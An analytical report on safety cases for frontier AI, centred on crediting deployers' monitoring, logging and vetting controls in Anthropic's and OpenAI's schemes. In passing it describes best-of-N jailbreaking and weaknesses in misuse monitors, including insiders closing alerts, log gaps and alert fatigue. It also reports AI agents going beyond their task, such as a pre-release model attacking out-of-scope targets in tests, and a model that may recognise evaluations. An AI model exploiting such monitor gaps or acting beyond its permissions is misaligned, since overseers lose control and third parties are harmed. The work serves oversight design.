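# How an AI developer can credit a deployer's operational controls in a safety case

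## Safety cases and the controls a deployer runs

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence behind each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car, healthcare and high-rise building industries adopted it later, and developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to do so since 2024. But another organization, such as a bank, hospital or software firm, often runs the AI system, and its staff review the alerts, approve the permissions and install the updates. A developer's safety case may rely heavily on this work, but how much credit the developer may give it depends on the evidence that the staff are doing it.

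A safety case has four parts, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches for an imaginary AI model. The claim sets the level of safety. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that tests can settle, here that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence consists of test results and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The operating context is the set of conditions under which all of this holds: who can access the model, how, and with which safeguards.

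The context in that sketch includes an AI assistant that flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. This control works only if someone reads the flags, and the sketch offers no evidence that anyone would. That omission is harmless in an illustration but would matter a great deal in a real safety case.

### How AI developers came to the idea

Two 2024 proposals, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, did the most to bring safety cases into AI. That year, the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. OpenAI followed in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based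 on reinforcement learning (training by reward). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) counted safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced.

Specialists in safety engineering have so far been critical of AI safety cases. A conventional safety case starts with the design and runs until the system's retirement, whereas the AI versions, as Feakins and colleagues read them, mostly argue at release that the developer has looked for problems and found none. They warn of "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. They also suggest that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it, whereas some of the AI work implies that arguments from an organisation's culture matter only for weak systems. Feakins and colleagues seem right, which makes the deployer's conduct harder to leave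 out of the safety case. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that have long used them, although most practitioners believe that they do.

### Three parties and four kinds of control

The developer builds the AI system and, in this report, writes the safety case. The deployer runs the system in its own work, and the end user is the person who interacts with it directly. If an insurance company buys access to a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs software by itself), the AI company is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's programmers are the end users. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as when an AI company gives the agent to its own engineers.

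An operational control is a safeguard that depends on what the deployer does day by day. It comes in four kinds:

- Monitoring: an analyst at the insurer opens the alerts that the agent sets off and decides whether to stop it.
- Maintenance: an administrator keeps the filters switched on and keeps both filters and model on the current version.
- Permits: a named manager has to agree before the agent gains a new permission, such as write access to the claims database.
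- Management: the insurer puts enough analysts on the Sunday night shift, trains them to recognise a dangerous command, and audits whether the other work still happens.

Management stops no accident by itself. It changes how often the other three fail.

What the deployer has to do depends on the setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot needs limits on the force it can apply to frail people. In a factory, the most important control may be the ability to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff start work. The manufacturer can supply a switch for this, but the factory is responsible for whether staff use it.

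### Credit and its arithmetic

Credit is the risk reduction that a safety case claims for a control. Engineers usually claim it for protection layers, which are safeguards that can each stop an accident alone if the others have failed. They measure a layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability, so a probability of 0.1 gives a factor of 10. Chemical plants customarily claim a factor of at most 10 for staff who answer an alarm.

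Suppose that the insurer's agent attempts something destructive once a year. An analyst who watches the alerts misses one such attempt in ten, and a separate approval step lets one in ten through. Then:

1 dangerous demand a year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year

That is one accident a century, and the two layers together have earned a factor of 100.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that a control does not fail from the same cause as the event it guards against or as another control that the case credits. Independence is easy to assume, and assuming it can make a system look much safer than it is. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with a set of techniques that each fail one time in ten. Ten of the weaker techniques would bring the risk down to one in ten billion,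 but that figure depends mostly on the assumption that their failures are independent.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several controls at once. Suppose the insurer's alerts and its approval step both read the same activity log, and half of each layer's failures happen because the log is down. Each layer still fails one time in ten, but together they now let through about 0.053 accidents a year, or one every 19 years instead of one a century. If log outages caused every failure, the rate would be 0.1 accidents a year, the same as with only one layer.

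This kind of failure can arise in many ways in AI systems, because the safeguard is often an AI model too. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) treats a guardrail's value as dependent on how independent its warning signal is of the model it monitors, and calls for measures of shared failure risk. McDermid and colleagues add that two supposedly different models are likely to have similar limitations if they were trained on the same data. So a deployer that uses one vendor's model to check the same vendor's agent probably gets less protection than two independent layers would provide. By contrast, the ATLAS experiment at CERN has a detector safety system that Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes as a dedicated layer that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine control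 system.

A common cause can also make controls fail at many deployers at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the outage as proof that one accepted change can do severe harm under ordinary oversight. Prompt updating is part of maintaining operational controls well, but it also exposes many deployers to the same faulty update. A developer therefore can't treat the controls of a thousand customers as independent if they all install its filter updates within the hour.

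### When an assumption becomes a credited control

"The deployer will review alerts" is an assumption, and the safety case does not apply if it is false. To credit alert review as a control, the developer needs evidence that the deployer does review alerts, and does so well enough to justify the number assigned to the control in the safety case. Useful evidence would include how many alerts the analysts opened, how long they took, who covered the night shifts, and how they handled test alerts planted without their knowledge.

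The planted alerts matter most because they bear directly on the probability of failure on demand. Analysts who miss one alert in ten would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. A clean run of 29 therefore gives decent support for a claimed failure probability of 0.1, provided that the planted alerts resemble real ones and nobody knew they were coming. It gives little support for a claim of 0.01. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without asking whether the pieces depend on one another. If all 29 alerts were planted in one afternoon, when the same attentive team was on duty, they should count as closer to one piece of evidence than to 29.

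Developers can miss this distinction even within their own company. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). The argument assumed that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. DeepMind labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but *Lessons from External Review* found only a short paragraph of assertion, with no formal threat model, worked example or case study. The safety case also did not describe the oversight or make clear whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

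The reviewers cite Knight Capital as a counterexample to the premise. In 2012 the trading firm put faulty code into service, sent unintended orders for 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million, although nobody there was being stealthy. The reviewers worked mainly from the public paper and had little contact with DeepMind, so the company may have better evidence, but in the published safety case, oversight by the developer's own colleagues is an assumption.

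DeepMind could at least have checked the deployer's controls directly. How much a developer can check depends on how much control it has over the deployer, and there are roughly three degrees of this.

A developer that is also the deployer can read the records, insert test alerts whenever it wants, and hire more analysts when the results are poor. It can therefore credit a control in its safety case with enough effort.

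Under a contract with inspection, the developer can write duties into the terms of sale, ask for logs, visit the deployer, and cut off access if the deployer has stopped maintaining the controls. Between audits, the developer relies on the results of the last one, which may be out of date because a deployer can drop a night shift within a week.

In the third case, the developer cannot check whether the deployer runs the controls. It can only publish instructions and ask whether the deployer follows them. This may be true when the customer keeps the monitoring records in its own cloud, and it is certainly true once the developer has released a model for anyone to download. A diligent deployer may well reduce the risk as much as any other, but the developer has no evidence of this and so cannot credit the deployer's controls.

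OpenAI sorts its safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. When a developer moves from internal to external deployment, it also moves from the first of these positions to one of the other two.

### What the AI literature offers a deployer

Most of the early work focused on the developer's own decision. Buhl and colleagues define frontier AI developers as organisations that design and train complete systems, and explicitly exclude firms that build products on top of them. The more recent *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats developers and deployers as separate actors with separate problems to solve. It also notes that what a frontier model can do depends on the tools and downstream systems connected to it, which the developer may never see.

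The fullest treatment is a twelve-week trial by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), reported in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The team played the staff of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write product code. The team tried to build RobotCorp's safety case on DeepMind's, much as a carmaker builds on the safety documents for a part it buys from a supplier.

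DeepMind's claim did not carry over to RobotCorp. DeepMind had made the claim for use inside Google and had assumed Google's oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. The harm thresholds also differed. The team took DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. There were also unresolved objections to the argument itself.

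The team designed RobotCorp's own controls. They limited the agent to product development, added monitoring of the code it wrote, and changed the robots to better withstand bad code. The claim would last three months, and an updated model would lose its right to merge code until RobotCorp had validated it again. Even then, the team had little evidence that the new controls were adequate, so they asked the chief executive to decide whether to pay for more development and evidence, instead of whether to deploy the agent. RobotCorp is fictional and the exercise took place on paper, so it cannot show how often real customers get stuck at this point. But the obstacles came from DeepMind's published document, and any real customer who used it would meet them too.

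Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply what railway engineers call safety application conditions, which list the assumptions under which the developer's claim holds and the duties of whoever builds the component into a larger system. They also ask developers to describe how the model fails and to tie capability results to an identified configuration. McDermid and colleagues would combine these pieces in a modular safety case, where an argument about the general-purpose model supports one about the whole system, including human oversight. They acknowledge that the developer's share would be hard. When one of them advised on an electric motor for cars, the variety of possible layouts made the analysis more complex than the analysis of one actual design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

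Under these proposals, the developer sends information to the deployer. The RobotCorp trial's recommendations include no way for a deployer to report back that it has met its duties, and no scale for converting such a report into credit. Even if the insurer sent perfect alert records, the developer could not use the recommendations to decide whether to assign a credit of 0.1, 0.5 or zero.

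## Misuse monitoring in the customer's own cloud

In November 2026 Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme that splits misuse monitoring between Anthropic and the customer, who is the deployer. Anthropic supplies the software that searches for misuse of its models, and the customer supplies the storage, the encryption keys and the people who deal with the alerts. By one account the customer also reports back to Anthropic on each alert, a kind of feedback that the RobotCorp recommendations lacked. The credit Anthropic could give these controls in a safety case depends on how much of the customer's work it can see without reading the customer's data.

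### From Anthropic's logs to the customer's

Until June 2026, eligible businesses could use any of Anthropic's generally available Claude models under zero data retention, meaning that the developer kept no copy of prompts and outputs after processing. On 9 June Anthropic excluded two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from that option. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse and went on general sale, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period for every prompt and output, on every platform that offered the two models.

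The reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns also spread their steps over many requests, and someone with a stolen access key can send requests that each look ordinary. A filter that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect these requests. This is a good argument for keeping the data for some time, though Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic never argued for 30 days specifically.

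Under the June rule, a small group of approved reviewers at Anthropic could read a conversation once the automated systems had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, the data stayed with Amazon, and Amazon's staff did any human review. This was a strong position for a safety case, at least where Anthropic did the reviewing, because Anthropic could count the flags its reviewers had opened and hire more reviewers if they fell behind.

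Many customers disliked the rule. Regulated firms told Anthropic that if another company held their data, they would have to notify all their own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audit. InfoQ (2026) described teams that had chosen Bedrock because of where it kept their data and now had to make an exception. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic later conceded in its August risk report, quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the rule would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

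On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced the alternative. Data would still accumulate for monitoring, but in the customer's own cloud account. More than 100 customers had contributed to the design, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Until the scheme was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as the end of that interim period on Bedrock.

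The interim period leaves a gap in any safety case that relies on this monitoring. Anthropic reasons that software cannot find a slow attack in traffic that nobody has stored. For up to four months, Anthropic could therefore claim risk reduction for these customers from the filters on single requests, but not from its monitoring across requests. The gap affects banks and other large firms, where a stolen key may be worth the most.

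The public beta opened on 23 November, after private testing by the investment firm Bridgewater, the software company Salesforce and the payments company Stripe.

### How an alert reaches the customer

Suppose a thief steals an access key from the insurer in the previous section and uses Claude to plan a break-in at another company, sending a few harmless-looking requests at a time.

Each request and answer goes into a storage account that the insurer rents from Amazon or Google, and the provider promptly deletes its temporary copy. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing the product documentation, reports that the stored records can also include the model's reasoning. The insurer pays for the storage and controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit logs.

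Accounts differ on how long the insurer must keep the records. The Stack wrote in September that customers would store data under their own retention policies, but Metz reported in November that the 30-day requirement remained. Metz's account is later and draws on Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, so 30 days is the better guess. If the insurer could keep records for only three days, the thief could wait a week between steps so that the records never showed two steps together.

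Automated software then searches the stored traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The insurer's keys keep Anthropic's employees out, but the software needs access to decrypt the records. The insurer can presumably end the monitoring by withdrawing that access.

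Turow described the scans to Metz as occasional, but the wording leaves it unclear whether they last 15 minutes or run 15 minutes apart. The September announcement also did not give the length of the rolling window of traffic that the software analyses together. If the software compares only the last two days of traffic, storing it for 30 days helps little against a patient attacker.

If the software recognises the thief's pattern, it creates a record that Anthropic calls a "Safety Case", called an "alert file" here because it is unrelated to a safety case in the engineering sense. The alert file contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. The insurer's security team can fetch it from cloud storage or through a programming interface, and can feed it into the system that collects the company's other security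 alerts.

Someone on that team now has to read what the thief wrote. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts. But Exame interprets the documentation to mean that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. Both can be true if the team uses the identifiers to find the same conversations in a separate, readable log. In that case the insurer needs to keep such a log, because without it an analyst has only a category and a number to work from.

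Anthropic receives an alert too, along with some monitoring metadata, but cannot open the conversations that triggered it. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the whole data flow stays in the provider's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. This leaves it unclear whether Anthropic still receives an alert when a customer buys through one of these services.

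The scheme also has limits that the thief could use. According to the documentation for Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for sending prompts to Claude. Abdullahi lists the exclusions: containers in which Claude runs code, uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, and workspaces set up for US health-privacy rules. Other monitoring may cover some of these, since Anthropic may hold the data under its ordinary terms, but a safety case would have to show that for each exclusion. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so two customers that use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may have quite different controls.

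### Five claims inside one safeguard

The claim that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards catches misuse is too broad to test. Five things have to go right between the thief's first request and someone cancelling the key, and different organisations control them.

| Claim | Who controls it | What Anthropic could check |
|---|---|---|
| The logs are complete | The provider writes them; the customer can delete them or withdraw access | Whether the number of records matches the number of requests, if the metadata includes a count |
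| The scan detects the attack | Anthropic designs the software; the cloud provider runs it on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Performance on staged attacks, but not attacks missed in real traffic |
| The alert reaches a person | The customer | Whether the case status changes, if Anthropic receives updates |
| The person judges it correctly | The customer | The verdict, if the customer reports one |
| The person acts in time | The customer | When the customer reports, but not whether the action worked |

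The arithmetic is harsher than for separate protection layers, whose failure probabilities multiply. Here one failed step is enough to defeat the safeguard, so the chances of success multiply instead. Suppose each step works nine times in ten, given that the steps before it have worked:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The safeguard would then miss 41% of attacks, a risk reduction factor of about 2.4. To reach the factor of 10 that chemical plants usually credit to staff who respond to an alarm, each step would have to work about 98% of the time. Even if Anthropic made the logs and the scan perfect, the three remaining steps, which depend on the customer's staff, would still limit the factor to 3.7.

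The claim that the logs are complete should be the easiest of the five to check. Anthropic, or the cloud provider on its behalf, knows how many requests it has served, and comparing that count with the number of stored records would expose a gap without revealing any conversation. Better still, the service could refuse new requests whenever it cannot write to the customer's storage, which engineers call failing closed. Complete logging would then be built into the product instead of being something the customer has to maintain. The September announcement does not describe what happens when storage becomes unavailable.

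Anthropic can test the scan by staging attacks in its own accounts, which shows whether the software recognises attacks that Anthropic has thought of. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers also read flagged conversations from real customers and could learn which flags were wrong. When customers hold the data, Anthropic cannot measure false alarms in real use unless customers report their verdicts on the flags. Missed attacks are hard to count under either arrangement.

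On Bedrock and Google Cloud, Anthropic also has to know that the provider is running the right version of the software. One technique for this is remote attestation, in which a computer produces cryptographic proof of the program it is running. Tetali, who leads the team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy and that an outsider can audit them. He lists software updates and incident handling among the unsolved problems. Even a complete solution would help only with the first two claims, because the other three are about staff, whom attestation does not cover.

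Anthropic could test the customer's staff with planted alerts. Its software creates the alert files, so it could send a realistic false alert with matching transcripts and time the response. At one planted alert a month, a single customer would need almost two and a half years to produce the run of 29 correct responses that would support a failure probability of 0.1. Pooling 100 customers would produce enough results within a month, but only to support a claim about the average customer. If the pool included a bank with analysts on duty all night and a start-up with none, the average would overstate the start-up's performance. Anthropic would have to group similar customers and repeat the tests regularly.

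### Whether the customer has to respond

How much credit a developer can give this monitoring depends on whether the customer must act on alerts. Anthropic's September announcement says that alerts go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". It doesn't require the customer to respond, set a deadline, or specify any consequence for leaving an alert unopened.

The November press accounts differ. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, and he advises companies that use Anthropic's own platform to assign a team that can respond within seven calendar days. Metz writes that the customer "can decide how to respond". Both accounts could be right if the customer must report within a week but may choose its own remedy, or if the scheme is voluntary and seven days is a target. Neither account mentions a penalty for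 failing to respond or for switching off the logs, so the announcement and the press coverage leave open whether the scheme is mandatory.

AWS has a clearer rule, though it predates the beta and applies to Bedrock in general. If its automated systems detect a possible violation, AWS may email the customer for information, and it may suspend access to any model if the customer does not reply. Suspension is a real sanction, but Amazon controls it, not the AI developer. The process also depends on someone reading the account's mailbox, and AWS reminds customers to keep that address current and monitored.

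If customers had to report within seven days or lose access, Anthropic would be in the middle position from the previous section, a developer with a contract and some means of inspection. It could count late reports and cut off the customers responsible. If reporting were voluntary, Anthropic would have a copy of the alert but wouldn't know what the customer did about it. Until Anthropic can point to a binding term, the safety case should treat reporting as voluntary and the customer's response as an assumption.

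Even a binding seven-day limit would help against only some kinds of harm. An espionage campaign that runs for two months could lose most of its value if the insurer cancels the stolen key on day seven. A coding agent deleting databases would finish long before then, and Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes. Anthropic names both kinds of threat, coordinated misuse and agents that behave destructively on their own. It could reasonably seek credit for the limit against slow campaigns but not against fast harms, which need a control that can block an action before it happens.

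### Who should read the alerts

Customers accepted human review but wanted their own staff to do it. Rules restrict who may see a law firm's privileged documents, a bank's market-sensitive information, or a drug company's safety reports. The customers' own staff already have the training and clearance to see this material.

Those staff also know what is normal in their company. Suppose the alert shows someone using Claude to probe the insurer's payment system for weaknesses. To a reviewer at Anthropic, this would look like an attack. An analyst at the insurer could check whether the company had hired testers to do this and, if it hadn't, cancel the key within minutes. The customer can also do things the developer can't, such as isolating a laptop or calling the employee whose account someone has used.

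The weakness is that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security noted in September. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how many alerts to expect, but a rough calculation shows that the workload depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the insurer runs 100,000 sessions with Claude a month and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, there will be 100 false alerts to review. At half an hour each, they take 50 hours, about a third of one analyst's month. If the software wrongly flags one session in 100, the reviews take 500 hours and need three full-time analysts.

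Staffing is only part of the problem. If the insurer suffers one real attack a year, its analysts will see about 1,200 false alerts for each true one, even at the lower rate. They will learn that closing an alert quickly is nearly always right. A stricter threshold would spare them some of this work but miss more attacks, and Anthropic has to choose the threshold without knowing how many analysts each customer has. Customer reports would help here too, by showing where the false alarms come from.

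When the threat comes from inside the company, the customer's review may also not be independent of the attack. A thief with an administrator's credentials may be able to misuse Claude and then close the case in the alert system. An employee who misuses Claude may be the analyst who receives the alert, or a friend of that analyst. If a firm's managers want to use Claude to spy on a competitor, the firm itself would receive the alerts. Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible for the scheme, which may exclude some dishonest customers but not dishonest employees of honest customers.

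A customer that fears losing access also has a reason to call a doubtful case a false alarm, because confirming misuse means telling its supplier that someone used its account to break the supplier's rules. Anthropic's reviewers had less reason to protect the customer's reputation, although their employer also wanted to keep the customer's business.

Customer staff are probably the better judges of a transcript, but they may not open it or report truthfully on it. Anthropic's copy of the alert could help, because an insider at the insurer presumably cannot delete it. Anthropic could follow up on a severe alert that nobody has closed and contact a second person whom the customer had named in advance. It could do both without reading any of the customer's data.

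### OpenAI's version

On 19 August, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar scheme called Private Safety Processing, which also searches for patterns across related interactions. Customer content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer holds. According to OpenAI's current documentation, customers who combine the system with zero data retention must use customer-controlled storage.

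The two schemes differ most in what happens after an alert. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity, much as Anthropic does. But OpenAI uses that information to decide whether to take enforcement action itself, so it can act against the thief's account even when none of the insurer's analysts are available. The customer can investigate in its own systems, and can appeal by choosing to share some of the content.

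OpenAI therefore has less need to credit the deployer's staff, since the last three claims no longer depend entirely on them. But it has to decide based on a label, so it may suspend an honest security tester or hesitate over a real attack because it can't tell the two apart. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found in August that neither company had defined precisely what counts as unsafe or published an independent audit of its design. The missing definition matters more for OpenAI's scheme, because a customer can lose its service over a wrong label before anyone has read a transcript.

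OpenAI also reserves the right to regain visibility by making a model ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer, after written notice. This can take two forms. In the first, the content goes into encrypted logs that OpenAI manages and that its staff do not read unless the law requires it. In the second, which OpenAI limits to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged. A safety case could use this second form as a fallback for when a customer stops responding, since OpenAI could then take over the reviewing. However, the fallback cannot start until OpenAI has given written notice, and it cannot recover conversations that nobody kept.

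Amazon's terms also show that the companies differ on what they consider necessary to store. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can opt out of this storage. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the standard rule is to keep all traffic. If Anthropic is right that the worst attacks consist of requests that each look harmless, storing only flagged traffic would miss many of those requests.

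Metz reports that OpenAI is also running an early test of private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them. A developer can currently run its filters on each request as it arrives, but with private inference any filter would have to run inside the sealed environment that holds the model. OpenAI would see only what that environment was built to release, so its design would affect safety as well as privacy. OpenAI could still gather evidence about a deployer's controls if the environment released the number of requests and alerts and the time each customer took to close the alerts. If it released nothing, OpenAI would be in the same position as a developer whose customers run the model on their own machines.

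## Cyber-capable models for vetted organisations

Security staff who test their own company's defences ask an AI model for the same things an attacker would, such as a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Generally available models mostly refuse these requests. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore give selected organisations a model that refuses less, after checking who they are and what they want it for. Unlike in the monitoring schemes in the previous section, the developer removes a safeguard here, so its safety case has to show what replaces it.

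Anthropic gives approved partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without Fable 5's extra safeguards. For Mythos 5 to be as safe in practice as Fable 5, the vetting, the partners' own controls and Anthropic's monitoring must together fully compensate for the missing safeguards.

Anthropic has kept access to Mythos, which it offers through its Project Glasswing, to a small group of organisations. Dataconomy (2026) put the number at around 50 in April. Anthropic can probably also see how these organisations use the model, because its 30-day retention rule covered Mythos 5 and the exemption it announced in September named only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

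OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), also from April, describes plans for a much larger group of thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year that someone steals its access and misuses it, 50 organisations would have one such theft every two years on average, and 500 would have five a year. Anthropic could also send someone to visit 50 partners. OpenAI would struggle to do that with hundreds of teams, so it has to rely more on forms, account settings and automated monitoring.

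### Requirements that rise with capability

OpenAI's programme, originally named Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Since August it has had two tiers, Blue and Red. The rules also depend on how OpenAI rates a model under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the top cyber rating, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the company's first model at that level. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, which it also rates as Critical.

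| Access | What the customer gets | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with ordinary refusals | No security vetting |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Verification and an approved defensive purpose; individuals also need a hardware security key |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Separate approval, open to organisations only (with some exceptions), and enforced single sign-on |
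| GPT-6 Cyber | The most capable cyber model | Red access, separate approval for this model and, by default, a list of permitted network addresses |

The requirements rise with capability. Blue alone is enough to reduce refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates one level below Critical, but not on Astra. In late November OpenAI loosened this slightly, and Blue users can now get reduced refusals on Astra if their organisation has Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, someone must also switch Red on for the request.

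Suppose the insurer's security team wants Red access to test the company's claims system. An administrator fills in a form about the company and the planned work, and the identity-checking firm Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, and may ask about the insurer's cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants to do and the accounts it will use. The question about capabilities comes closest to covering how the insurer runs its security in practice, but OpenAI's help pages do not give the standard an answer must meet.

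For business customers, OpenAI may verify the organisation as a whole instead of each person in it. It would then be up to the insurer to find out whether its own analysts are trustworthy.

After approval, the insurer must decide who gets access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator turns them on for named staff or for one project, which may be used only for the company's internal work. This design is sensible because the safeguards stay in place if the administrator forgets to change the setting.

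### What vetting has to replace

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports August measurements of how often OpenAI's models complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the filters around the model but not the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

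If the refusals counted as a protection layer, the ordinary ones would have a risk reduction factor of about 67, and those of GPT-5.6-Cyber a factor of barely more than 1. To keep the risk where it was, other controls would have to supply the difference:

95.0% ÷ 1.5% ≈ 63

The real loss is probably smaller, because skilled attackers could already get around many refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. But the figure still shows the limits of an identity check. Suppose that 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse would come from people who could not pass vetting, and five would come through approved accounts, from thieves or dishonest employees. Vetting that kept out all 95 would reduce attempts by a factor of only 20. The remaining factor of about 3 would have to come from how the approved organisations guard their accounts and supervise their staff, and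 from OpenAI's monitoring. Thieves also have more reason to steal an account that refuses less, so the share of attempts through approved accounts could be higher. If it were ten in 100, perfect vetting would reduce attempts by a factor of only 10, and the other controls would need to supply a factor of more than 6.

Vetting does even less to stop an AI agent from attacking targets nobody asked it to attack. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a pre-release Astra with its cyber classifiers off completed unrequested simulated attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. An honest insurer would pass every identity check and still have this problem, so vetting has a risk reduction factor of 1 against it.

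OpenAI has tried to fix this problem through training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports a test that put an out-of-scope service within the model's reach. GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of runs without safety instructions and in every run with them. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and it had trained the model on a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the model may have learned to recognise this kind of test. Even if the result is taken as accurate, the 0.07% failure rate without safety instructions means that an insurer running 10,000 similar jobs would expect seven failures.

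### Does OpenAI say what vetting is worth?

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its vetting checks to prevent all misuse, but that, combined with its other safeguards, they "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm". It does not quantify this reduction there, in its August announcement or in its help pages.

The Next Web argued in August that the Preparedness Framework governs what a model can do but not who may have it. OpenAI could release GPT-5.6-Cyber to customers because it rated the model below Critical, while Astra had to wait. Astra's system card, published three weeks later, connected capability to access by listing OpenAI's updated trusted-access programme among the measures that mitigate the risks of a Critical model. OpenAI's argument that the release is safe therefore relies partly on vetting. By the standard in the first section, OpenAI needs evidence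 of how well vetting works, such as the share of testers' fake applications that it approves.

### What customers must do, and what OpenAI only recommends

Under the contract terms OpenAI had in force in August, the customer warrants that its application is true and must report any material change. Only its own staff may use the access, only for approved security work, and only if they need it. The customer is responsible for everything done under its credentials, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects someone has stolen or misused them.

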